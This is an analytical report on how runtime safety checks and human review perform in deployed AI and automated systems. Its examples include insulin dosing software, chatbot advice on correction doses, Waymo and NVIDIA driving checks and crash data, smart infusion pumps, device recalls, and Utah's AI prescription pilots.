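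Exercise was harder for the system to handle. In 16 of 82 supervised exercise sessions, participants had to interrupt their workout and take glucose because their level had fallen below 70 mg/dL, though it never fell below 54. Stopping the pump could not remove insulin already in the body, so the effective fallback was taking sugar under supervision.

Human trials seldom measure how much a check contributes, because removing it could endanger participants. For example, Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial by Jacobs and colleagues of two systems that adjust insulin for exercise. Both systems used the same neural network to suspend insulin when it predicted low glucose, so the trial could compare the two dosing algorithms but could not measure how many episodes of low glucose the shared check had prevented.

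A trial can still record how often a check acts. In a trial of PEPPER, software that recommends mealtime doses, safety limits constrained a median of 5 percent of recommendations. This is closer to the rate expected of a safety check than the 100 percent in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. However, it does not show how many of those recommendations would have been unsafe without the limits.

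### Doctors and patients as the check

Most people with type 1 diabetes inject insulin rather than use a pump, so software can only recommend a dose for them. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) tested such software on 84 adults for 12 weeks. Half used an app with an ordinary dose calculator. The other half used the same app with an algorithm that reviewed the past week's glucose readings and recommended new settings for their daily background dose and mealtime doses.

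The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It fell from 8.6 to 8.1 percent with the algorithm and from 8.6 to 8.5 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 0.40 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). No participant had severe low glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. The sensors showed no difference between the groups in time spent in, above or below the target glucose range. Overall, the results suggest a modest benefit, with no sign of added harm.

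The trial also required a member of the clinical team to approve the algorithm's changes before the patient saw them if they added up to more than 30 percent. This happened 50 times, and the team approved the changes without modification every time. Patients overrode 41 of the 504 recommendations, or about 8 percent.

Rodrigues and colleagues report an acceptance rate almost as high in another trial, where hospital doctors in China adopted 98.9 percent of an AI system's insulin recommendations for patients with type 2 diabetes. Those patients' glucose control was no worse than that of patients whose doses senior specialists chose.

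A high approval rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that reviewers approved everything by habit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors reject 11. Those 11 could include all 10 unsafe recommendations or none of them. Similarly, the 50 approvals in the trial by Kobayati and colleagues provide little evidence about whether the team would have stopped a bad change.

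To measure how often reviewers catch unsafe recommendations, experimenters need to mix some in with sound ones and count how many the reviewers catch. They can do this safely with simulated patients. If reviewers caught all 59 planted errors, the experimenters could be 95 percent confident that the true catch rate was above 95 percent, at least for errors of that kind.

The reviewer's information matters as much as their attention. In the earlier example, 8 units is the dose a doctor would calculate from a 60-gram meal and a glucose of 220. A reviewer who did not know about the 3 units of insulin on board could recalculate the dose carefully and still approve the overdose.

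Patients are more willing to change a recommended dose, though not always in the safer direction. In a trial of the dose adviser ABC4D, they accepted 78.7 percent of its mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5 percent from an ordinary calculator, and their changes tended to reduce the dose. The adviser did not improve their glucose control. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, a neural network detected meals and recommended insulin for them. When it had correctly detected a meal, participants or the clinical team adjusted the dose 54.5 percent of the time. They reduced it only once, by 1.5 units. A person who reviews a dose may therefore add risk as well as remove it.

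Doctors' past decisions can also serve as a check. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues cite a system by Peng and colleagues for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AI could choose only treatments that doctors had chosen in more than 1 percent of the 300 most similar cases, or at least four cases. This rules out bizarre doses without involving a doctor in every decision. However, it would allow a mistake that doctors had made in four of those cases and block a better treatment that none had tried.

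### Advice from language models

Caregivers of children with diabetes may also ask a chatbot what to do. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how language models answer when a caregiver reports high glucose. They wrote 120 basic questions by combining six glucose values, from 250 to 400 mg/dL, with 20 descriptions of a child with type 1 diabetes. Versions with added details about insulin, meals or treatment brought the total to 600.

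The researchers asked four models from Anthropic and OpenAI all 600 questions through their APIs, and asked the Claude and ChatGPT chat services 50 of the basic questions. They counted an answer as a failure if it recommended an immediate correction dose without adequately warning about insulin that might still be active from earlier doses. A warning that applied only to later doses did not count as adequate. Another language model classified the answers, and its classifications agreed closely with those of a person who reviewed 200 of the answers.

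On the basic questions, the failure rate ranged from 34.2 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98 percent for the ChatGPT chat service. The Claude chat service failed 58 percent of the time. The chat services answered fewer questions than the models tested through programming interfaces, so small differences in the rates mean little, but the 64-point gap between Opus 5.5 and ChatGPT is far too large to be chance.

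These failures could be dangerous even when the dose is small. Suppose a child's glucose is 310 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 100. A full correction is 2 units, which almost any dose cap would allow. If the child still has 1.5 units active from an earlier dose, only half a unit is needed, and the full correction could cause a severe low.

When the question mentioned a recent insulin dose or meal, the models were less likely to recommend an immediate correction, and failures became very rare in all four models tested this way. When the question said only that the child took separate background and mealtime insulin, the failure rate was at most 38.3 percent in each model. The models could evidently use the relevant fact when the question included it, and their main fault was giving advice without first obtaining it.

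The study measured missing warnings, not injuries. Healey and colleagues wrote the questions, and real caregivers may give more detail or upload a log of doses. Many children also have a care plan that specifies how often to give a correction, which could prevent stacking even if the chatbot does not warn about it. A caregiver without such a plan would have to notice the missing warning on their own.

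Healey and colleagues recommend that systems for patients verify recent insulin use before suggesting a correction dose. Software can enforce this with a simple runtime check that withholds any suggested dose until the user has entered the time and size of the last one. A separate program can then calculate the dose, so it does not depend on the language model's arithmetic.

A trial by Nayak and colleagues, which Rodrigues and colleagues review, used a similar division of work for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients told an Amazon Alexa voice assistant their morning glucose, and clinician-approved rules set the next day's background insulin dose. After eight weeks, 81 percent of these patients had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25 percent under standard care, and none had an episode of severely low blood glucose. The trial was small and relied on self-reported readings.

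## What the records of deployed vehicles and aircraft show

Companies that put AI-driven cars on public roads publish a good deal about crashes but very little about the runtime checks meant to prevent them. Most of what outsiders know about those checks comes from the companies' own articles and brochures, which describe the designs but give no measurements of how well the checks work.

### Waymo's validation layer and its Critic

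Waymo's own account of its "demonstrably safe AI", from December 2025, gives some idea of what information the car's separate validation layer can use. The parts of Waymo's foundation model exchange information mainly as long lists of numbers that people cannot read. The model also produces a plain inventory of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo says this inventory makes it possible to validate a trajectory while the car is driving.

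A layer that compares the planned path with the inventory can reject a path that runs through a listed cyclist, whatever led the planner to propose it. But the layer would still depend on what the car perceives. If the model has mistaken a fallen cyclist for a shadow, the inventory contains no cyclist and the path passes.

The part of the model that generates trajectories also supplies signals for validating them, so the check may depend partly on the planner it is meant to test. This matters less if the validation layer has another source of evidence, such as the simple lidar detector in *Perception simplex*. Waymo does not say whether the layer has one.

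The Critic, which searches driving logs for faults, has even more in common with the driver. Waymo adapts its foundation model into large "teacher" models for driving, simulation and criticism, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. One student drives the car and another searches the logs. The Critic also helps train the driver in simulation and verifies the fixes for faults it found.

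This kind of training removes faults that the Critic can detect, so the Critic will miss a growing share of those that remain. If it finds few faults in the logs after the training, that is weaker evidence of good driving than it would have been before. Crashes and public complaints can still reveal faults that the Critic misses.

### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, by the company's head of automotive, Ali Kani, describes two systems that run side by side. One is an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a trajectory. The other is a "classical safety stack", which divides the work into conventional stages.

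A diagram in a brochure from NVIDIA (2025) shows how the company combines two such systems. Both send their output to safety guardrails, which also receive signals about anomalies and uncertainty. The guardrails send the car's controls either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. This is roughly the Simplex design, with the end-to-end model as the untrusted controller.

Sha's original version required a simple, verified fallback, and it is unclear how close NVIDIA comes to that. The company describes its newer guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, but those rules still depend on a state estimate. According to NVIDIA's safety report, its driving software produces this estimate with a mix of neural networks and traditional signal processing, so a correct rule may still receive a wrong distance, as happened with the warehouse robot.

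Two systems that interpret the sensor data separately are less likely to make the same perception error than two that share an interpretation, but they can also disagree. If the end-to-end model finds the road clear and the conventional stack detects an obstacle, the guardrails have to determine which result to use, and braking at every disagreement would cause many false alarms. NVIDIA's safety report mentions research into predicting which anomalies a car can safely ignore, but it doesn't give a rule for settling such disagreements or a count of them.

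The driver is a further check, because NVIDIA describes the CLA's system as Level 2 driver assistance. If heavy rain impairs the sensors, for example, NVIDIA designed the system to return control to the driver, or to stop the car safely if it detects significant danger.

Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-testing programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025, when it tested 49 models. The relevant parts of the rating cover functions such as automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. These tests can show that the car brakes for a pedestrian on a test track, but they do not measure how often the conventional stack catches a mistake by the end-to-end model in city traffic.

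### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash record on a regularly updated web page. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, counting injuries to anyone inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in 3.77 per million miles over the same distance. By that estimate, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total.

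Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where its cars operate, excluding freeways. They count the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. Finally, they raise the rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police.

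Without the last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. Location affects the comparison more than this adjustment does. Waymo's rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, mainly because the San Francisco benchmark is much higher.

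The 0.67 rate corresponds to about 180 crashes. Random variation in that count alone would put the reduction between roughly 79 and 85 percent, but the benchmark is also uncertain. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily put a margin of error on the correction for unreported crashes, which uses a national figure that may not suit each city. The company also cannot adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

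Serious injuries are rarer, so the estimate is less certain. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. This is a 95 percent reduction, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

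The fact that driverless cars often have nobody inside to injure cannot explain most of the difference in injuries. Waymo's cars deploy their airbags whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent, with no correction for unreported crashes.

Waymo's cars are newer than most cars on the road, but their age made little difference to the results of a study of insurance claims that Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars of all ages, and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

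### An outside count

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method to compare the same fleet with human drivers. They excluded crashes in the companies' federal reports that were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. When unsure, they kept the crash in.

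For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers' rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The table compares the two analyses for injury crashes alone.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Waymo injury crashes | About 180 | 14 |
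| Waymo rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The reductions nearly match, although both rates are more than twice as high in Waymo's analysis. The rates are higher partly because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues generally left out crashes in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

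Despite the close match, the estimates for San Francisco also differ widely. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers a wider urban area that includes Oakland, and Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's weighting suits its cars' routes better, but it makes the result depend on a more complicated model of where crashes happen.

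The IIHS analysis is not entirely independent of Waymo. Only Waymo publishes the mileage, and two of the three IIHS researchers co-wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo's researchers. However, only a very large error in the mileage would change the conclusion. Waymo's injury rate would equal its human benchmark only if the cars had driven less than a fifth of the reported distance.

There is therefore strong evidence that these cars crash less often than the average human driver on the same streets. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the advantage over sober, attentive drivers is probably smaller. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

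### Why the crash rate cannot measure the check

Waymo's low crash rate results from its whole operation, so it does not show whether the validation layer contributes a great deal or almost nothing. Using software instead of a human driver also removes the risk of drunk driving or phone use at the wheel, the cars have many sensors, and staff can assist a car remotely in a confusing situation.

Leaving aside crashes that other drivers cause, the rate of injury crashes is roughly

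unsafe proposals per mile × share the check misses × share of missed hazards that injure someone

If one missed hazard in ten causes an injury crash, a rate of 0.67 such crashes per million miles means 6.7 missed hazards over the same distance. That rate could come from a poor planner that makes 670 unsafe proposals per million miles with a check that stops 99 percent of them, or from a good planner that makes 6.7 with a check that stops none.

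The difference matters when conditions change. If fog made both planners ten times worse and the checks worked as before, both cars would crash ten times as often. But if the fog also kept the first car's check from detecting errors, that car would crash up to 1,000 times as often. Anyone deciding whether to let the cars into a foggier city would want to know which kind they had, and they couldn't determine that from the crash record.

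A check can also cause crashes, for example by braking needlessly in front of another car. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Its advantage in these collisions is 48 percent, the smallest among the main crash types, compared with 96 percent at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 13 times and hit the vehicle ahead twice.

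Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind at a rate 40 percent lower than for human drivers, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. This is mildly reassuring about needless braking but does not rule it out, because a car that braked only when necessary might have been hit even less often. Waymo's comparison would also exclude a crash in which a Waymo car stopped for no reason and two drivers behind it swerved into each other, because nothing touched the Waymo car.

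Comparing software versions might help isolate the check's effect, but Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. Teoh and colleagues give rates by year, which fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Between those years, Waymo's annual driverless mileage grew more than fourfold and the company began driverless operation in Austin, so the lower crash rate could have many causes.

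Waymo could estimate the validation layer's contribution from its own logs by simulating the trajectories that the layer rejects, as its engineers did for the takeovers by human operators in 2019. Simulation would be less reliable for rejections caused by a misread sensor, but even a rough estimate would be more informative about the layer than crash totals from another 100 million miles.

### A check that pilots rarely notice

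The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It leaves the pilot's commands unaltered until the predicted path comes too close to the ground, then takes over.

The recovery of the unconscious student pilot in May 2016 shows how late the automatic system acts. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, first radioed an order to recover when the jet passed 12,500 feet. A recorded cockpit voice called out "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet. The instructor repeated the order at 11,000 and again at 9,000 feet, and the automatic recovery began at about the time of that third call.

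The jet was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so the instructor had recognised the danger about four seconds before the system acted. If the system had acted then, the jet would have had about 3,500 feet more room. But a conscious pilot might fly a similar dive on purpose and pull out unaided, and a system that intervened four seconds earlier would interrupt many such dives. The designers' limit of 1.5 seconds to spare is about 1,350 feet at that rate of descent.

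Acting late also makes the record easier to interpret. When Auto GCAS takes over, investigators need to work out only what would have happened in the next second or two, and the ground does not react to what the aircraft does. In the 2016 case, the pilot was unconscious and nothing else was about to stop the dive, so that one event is enough to show that the check prevented a crash. A car's validation layer may reject a trajectory several seconds before any possible contact, when the planner could still correct itself or another driver could give way, so each rejection is much harder to judge.

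Auto GCAS has another advantage over a check that uses the same evidence as the planner. Its terrain map and navigation data do not depend on the pilot's perception or judgement, so they are unaffected when the pilot is unconscious or has lost track of the horizon. Its remaining weak points are its own sensors and map.

To calculate the system's success rate, investigators would need to count the crashes it failed to prevent as well as its saves. The system records every automatic recovery, so the Air Force can review both saves and false alarms. The Air Force has to use accident investigations and other flight data to find cases in which the system should have acted but did not.

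### What the public data leave out

Waymo's data page does not report how many trajectories its validation layer rejected or changed, so it gives no estimate of how many of those interventions were false alarms. It also omits how often cars requested remote assistance and whether the answers were right. NVIDIA's brochure lists more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors" and two million daily integration tests, but these figures reflect the effort that went into the system, not how often a monitor stopped a dangerous plan on the road.

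The records also omit near misses. The closest substitute is data on very minor contacts. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Such contacts may reveal a weakness before it injures anyone, but a car that passes ten centimetres from a cyclist does not appear in the data.

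For most other companies, outsiders cannot even calculate a crash rate. The federal reports that Teoh and colleagues examined included 141 crashes involving Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, and 53 involving Zoox, which Amazon owns. Without adequate mileage figures, the researchers could not tell whether those counts were high or low.

If companies published only a count of interventions, it would be easy to misread. If a validation layer rejected 500 trajectories per million miles one year and 1,000 the next, the planner might have become worse, the check stricter or the streets busier. A company with a cautious check would also look worse than one with no check. The count would be much more informative if companies also published the software version, the driving conditions and a random sample of rejected trajectories, with an outside reviewer's judgement of how many of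 those would have led to harm.

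## What the records of deployed medical systems show

Companies that run driverless cars do not publish how often their runtime checks intervene, but hospitals have long counted this for infusion pumps, simpler machines that deliver drugs into a vein. A nurse proposes the dose and software checks it against fixed limits, so no AI is involved. The pumps are relevant here because they supply the longest record of dose checks in everyday use, including how people respond to alarms.

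### Soft and hard limits

The first infusion pumps accepted a rate in millilitres per hour and had no information about the drug. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* dates the change to the end of the twentieth century, when manufacturers added software to catch dosing errors. By 2002 the Emergency Care Research Institute, which evaluates medical equipment, required this software before recommending a "smart" pump.

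The software contains a *drug library*, a list of drugs with standard concentrations and dose limits that each hospital can adapt. A dose beyond a *soft limit* triggers a warning that the nurse can override, but the nurse cannot give a dose beyond a *hard limit* while using the library.

Suppose a drug library sets a soft limit of 10 units an hour and a hard limit of 20 for an insulin drip, and a nurse means to enter 5. If the nurse types 50, the pump won't start the infusion. If the nurse types 15, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can dismiss. If the nurse types 9, the pump shows no warning, although the patient would get nearly twice the intended dose.

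*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes such pumps, and the data come from a single type of pump.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 checked infusions | Share that staff overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Cannot override |
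| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change from the current rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Staff overrode about 3.7 million of 3.8 million warnings. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since nurses often raise a dose in steps as a patient needs more. Others may have been mistakes, so the override rate is not a false-alarm rate. The data do not include the drug or the reason for each override. If one in 1,000 of the overridden soft-limit warnings concerned a dangerous dose, about 1,200 dangerous doses went ahead.

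Staff who see constant warnings also learn to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue. One remedy is to adjust the limits before anyone uses the pumps. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers did this for a neonatal intensive care unit, using test cases based on the unit's reports of medication errors.

### Catches and bypasses

Souza and colleagues call an alert that leads to reprogramming a "good catch." They counted 425,898, or about 3 for every 100 checked infusions, and 68 percent of these came from hard limits. But the count includes every hard-limit alert, whatever the nurse did next. A nurse can respond to such an alert by leaving the library and running the pump in basic mode, which has no dose limits. If the nurse then gave the same dose, the counts of good catches and unchecked infusions would each rise by one.

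Excluding the hard-limit alerts leaves about 136,000 good catches, in which a nurse could have continued but chose to change the settings. These changes followed 3.6 percent of the warnings that staff were free to override. Even in these cases, the original dose may have been harmless.

*The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) cites an older two-year study by Larsen and colleagues, in which smart pumps prevented 1,136 errors in an adult intensive care unit. Of these, 74, or about one in fifteen, were among the most severe.

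Staff ran 3.9 percent of the infusions in Souza and colleagues' data (542,051) in basic mode, which applies no dose limits. The share ranged from under 1 percent to 27 percent across sets of records. Because no limits applied, the alert counts can't be used to estimate errors in these infusions.

Staff sometimes bypass the library for reasons other than carelessness. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, nurses bypassed it by using basic mode for 11 to 16 percent of infusions. The researchers asked why and learned that the library lacked many of the fluids the unit gave. Adding those fluids might solve the problem in a way that telling nurses to follow the rules would not.

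### Recalls of insulin systems

For automated insulin delivery, the public record consists mostly of adverse-event reports and recalls. In the United States, manufacturers, hospitals and patients send these reports to an FDA database called MAUDE. A report that someone had severely low blood glucose while using an automated pump may not establish the cause. The sensor may have been wrong, the algorithm may have given too much insulin, or the user may have entered a meal and then not eaten it.

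Recalls are more informative because the manufacturer has to describe the fault. In 2023 Insulet corrected a smartphone app for its Omnipod 5 pump. The app's dose calculator ignored a decimal point if the user typed it first, so ".5" could become 5 units. A cap of 10 units per dose would not have caught this error.

The following year, Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA's recall notice listed 224 injuries and no deaths. A check on the algorithm's doses would not have helped, because the pump could shut down even if the algorithm chose every dose correctly.

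In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give false low readings over long periods. The company traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about 3 million sensors in the United States. Abbott and FDA both reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault. By Abbott's count, 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States.

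Many people use readings from these sensors to decide their own doses, but the Libre 3 Plus also sends readings to some automated pumps, including the twiist. The totals do not separate these two uses, so they do not show how often an automated system acted on a false reading.

Clinical trials are a better guide to how often automated systems cause serious harm, because researchers know how many people took part. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 28 randomised trials in which every commercial system reduced the time patients spent with low glucose. Rates of severe lows and of ketoacidosis were similar across the systems. However, trial participants get more supervision than most patients, and a trial cannot reveal a fault in a batch of sensors that reached the market after it ended.

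### How a false reading defeats a dose check

An artificial pancreas delivers too much insulin when its glucose sensor reads too high and too little when the sensor reads too low (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016, *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*). A runtime check that uses the same reading will usually approve the wrong dose.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL but the sensor shows 220. The patient has not eaten and has no insulin on board, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. The algorithm proposes 2 units to reach a target of 120. The check predicts a final value of 220 − 100 = 120 and allows the dose, but the patient's actual glucose falls towards 20, which is life-threatening.

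The Abbott fault works in the other direction. If glucose is 250 and the sensor shows 65, the pump stops insulin and the patient's glucose keeps rising. A check designed to prevent low glucose would not intervene, since stopping insulin is the most cautious response to a low reading. An auditor who later read the pump's log would see low glucose and a correct response. Only evidence from outside the loop, such as a finger-prick test or a hospital blood test, would reveal the error.

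Software can easily detect a missing reading, and Blauw and colleagues recommend switching to a fallback, such as the patient's preset basal rate, after 10 to 20 minutes without data. A wrong reading is harder to detect. Some errors are brief, as when a sleeping patient lies on the sensor and lowers its readings for 15 to 30 minutes. Others can last until the next finger-prick test, which might be 12 or 48 hours away. Blauw and colleagues suggest a second or third finger-prick test when the result differs from the sensor reading, because the blood meter can be wrong too.

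A second sensor would provide more frequent comparisons. If one sensor showed the true value of 120 and the other showed 220, the disagreement could trigger an alarm. Averaging the two readings would give 170 and a dose of 1 unit, which would still lower glucose to 70. If both sensors came from the same faulty production line, they might show the same wrong value.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

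In Utah, AI systems now make some prescribing decisions under agreements that relax certain state rules. The first pilot, run by Doctronic, began in January 2026. A patient pays $4 to ask for a renewal of a clinician's prescription for one of about 190 drugs. The list excludes controlled drugs and injections. According to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chatbot confirms the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

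Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes three stages of review for Doctronic's AI prescription renewals in Utah. Physicians approve the first 250 requests in each drug group before the renewals go out, and review the next 1,000 after they go out. The system then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second stage and a random sample in the third.

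The difference between the two accounts matters because, if one renewal in 200 were faulty, 1,000 reviewed requests would almost certainly include at least one fault, while a sample of 100 would have about a 60% chance of including none.

Fierce Healthcare also gives results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every request. Per 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

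- The AI recommended renewal for 720. The first physician agreed with about 655 of these and wanted more information for the other 65.
- A second physician looked at those 65 and approved most of them, which left about 22 renewals that neither physician approved.
- The AI declined to renew the other 280. Physicians considered about 87 of these decisions overly cautious.

Doctronic reached its widely quoted figure of 97 percent agreement by counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91 percent that the first approved, and had questioned 9 percent of those, both physicians would have approved only 83 percent of the AI's recommendations. The reviewers also worked for the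 company. The state has since started its own review, with ten volunteer clinicians.

A more basic limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests. If a test last month showed that a patient's dose was too high, and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and both reviewers could approve the wrong dose. An article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results, and noted that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

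The American College of Physicians makes a similar point in a letter to Utah's medical licensing board, saying that a renewal may depend on symptoms, laboratory monitoring and changes in a patient's condition, among other things. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' health records, and compares this with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair because a doctor who renews a prescription in a hurry may not look at the blood tests either, although a doctor who has the record can check it when something seems wrong.

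In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, complaining that the state had not consulted it. The pilot continued, and the state and the board later set up a joint working group.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health's AI issue first-time prescriptions, but only for acne and from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physician review loosens in three stages. The table compares Nolla's scheme with Doctronic's, relying on Nonalgorithmic's account for Doctronic.

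| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a new prescription |
| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | A few acne treatments |
| Physician approves beforehand | First 250 requests in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 in each group | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later stage | AI refers cases under its own rules | Physician checks a weekly sample |

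Physician review is a runtime check in the first stage and an audit in the later ones. Nolla's AI makes a harder decision, because no clinician has already chosen the drug, but a bad acne cream will usually do less harm than the wrong dose of a heart drug. The lower harm is a reasonable argument for a shorter first stage, but a fault that affected one patient in 200 would probably not appear among the first 100 patients, and would still have an 8 percent chance of not appearing among the first 500.

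The weekly sample can reveal problems that develop later, such as a change in the AI model or in the kind of patients who use the service. Larger samples tend to reveal these problems sooner. If physicians checked 20 decisions a week, they would need ten weeks on average to come across a fault that affected one decision in 200.

Nolla's scheme is too new to have produced useful results, but it provides for outside checks from the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets auditors vetted by the office receive de-identified patient data to validate the company's figures.

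Another renewal pilot adds triggers for human review based on the patient's condition. According to a web page from the Utah Department of Commerce, signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy lead to immediate review by a clinician, and a patient can ask for human review at any time. The signs trigger a review only if the patient reports them or the AI recognises them in the conversation.

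### Directions on a medicine label

Amazon Pharmacy has used AI for a narrower task, turning a prescriber's note into clear directions for the patient. Pais and colleagues described the system, MEDIC, in a 2024 article in *Nature Medicine*. A small language model, trained on 1,000 expert-labelled examples, extracts the main parts of the direction, such as the dose and how often to take it. Fixed pharmacy rules assemble these parts into a sentence, and automatic safety checks run before staff use it.

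The design limits what the language model can do. For a note such as "1 tab po bid", the model only has to identify one tablet, by mouth, twice a day. It does not write the final sentence, so it has fewer chances to add a plausible but false instruction. It could still misread "twice a day" as "twice a week", and a rule that only required a dose and a frequency would not catch the error.

During a trial in the live pharmacy, MEDIC reduced near misses by 33 percent, with a confidence interval of 26 to 40 percent. A near miss is an error that staff caught and corrected before the medicine reached the patient, so the reduction could mean that there were fewer errors or that staff caught fewer of them.

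Suppose staff caught 90 of every 100 errors before MEDIC was introduced. If MEDIC cut the errors to 67 and staff still caught 90 percent, near misses would fall by a third, from 90 to 60, and about 7 errors would reach patients instead of 10. Near misses would also fall to 60 if there were still 100 errors but staff trusted the software and caught only 60 of them, and 40 errors would then reach patients.

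A separate test, which did not depend on busy staff noticing the errors, supports the more favourable explanation. When experts reviewed 1,200 prescriptions, two other AI systems made 1.5 and 4.4 times as many such errors as MEDIC. One of the two used the leading general-purpose language models of the time, which are now long out of date, so the test does not show how MEDIC would compare with current models.

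### Harm that goes unreported

An injury enters a database only if someone notices it, connects it with the device or the AI system, and reports it. If each step happened half the time, the database would contain one injury in eight. The proportion reported can also change. After a recall, people who had blamed themselves for a bad night may decide that the sensor was at fault. Some of them will be wrong, and the number of reports can rise while the devices are getting safer.

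Doctronic has reported no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report harm from a prescription renewal when it "becomes aware" of the harm. A patient who goes to hospital two months into a 90-day renewal may never tell the company, and the hospital may not know that an AI system renewed the prescription.

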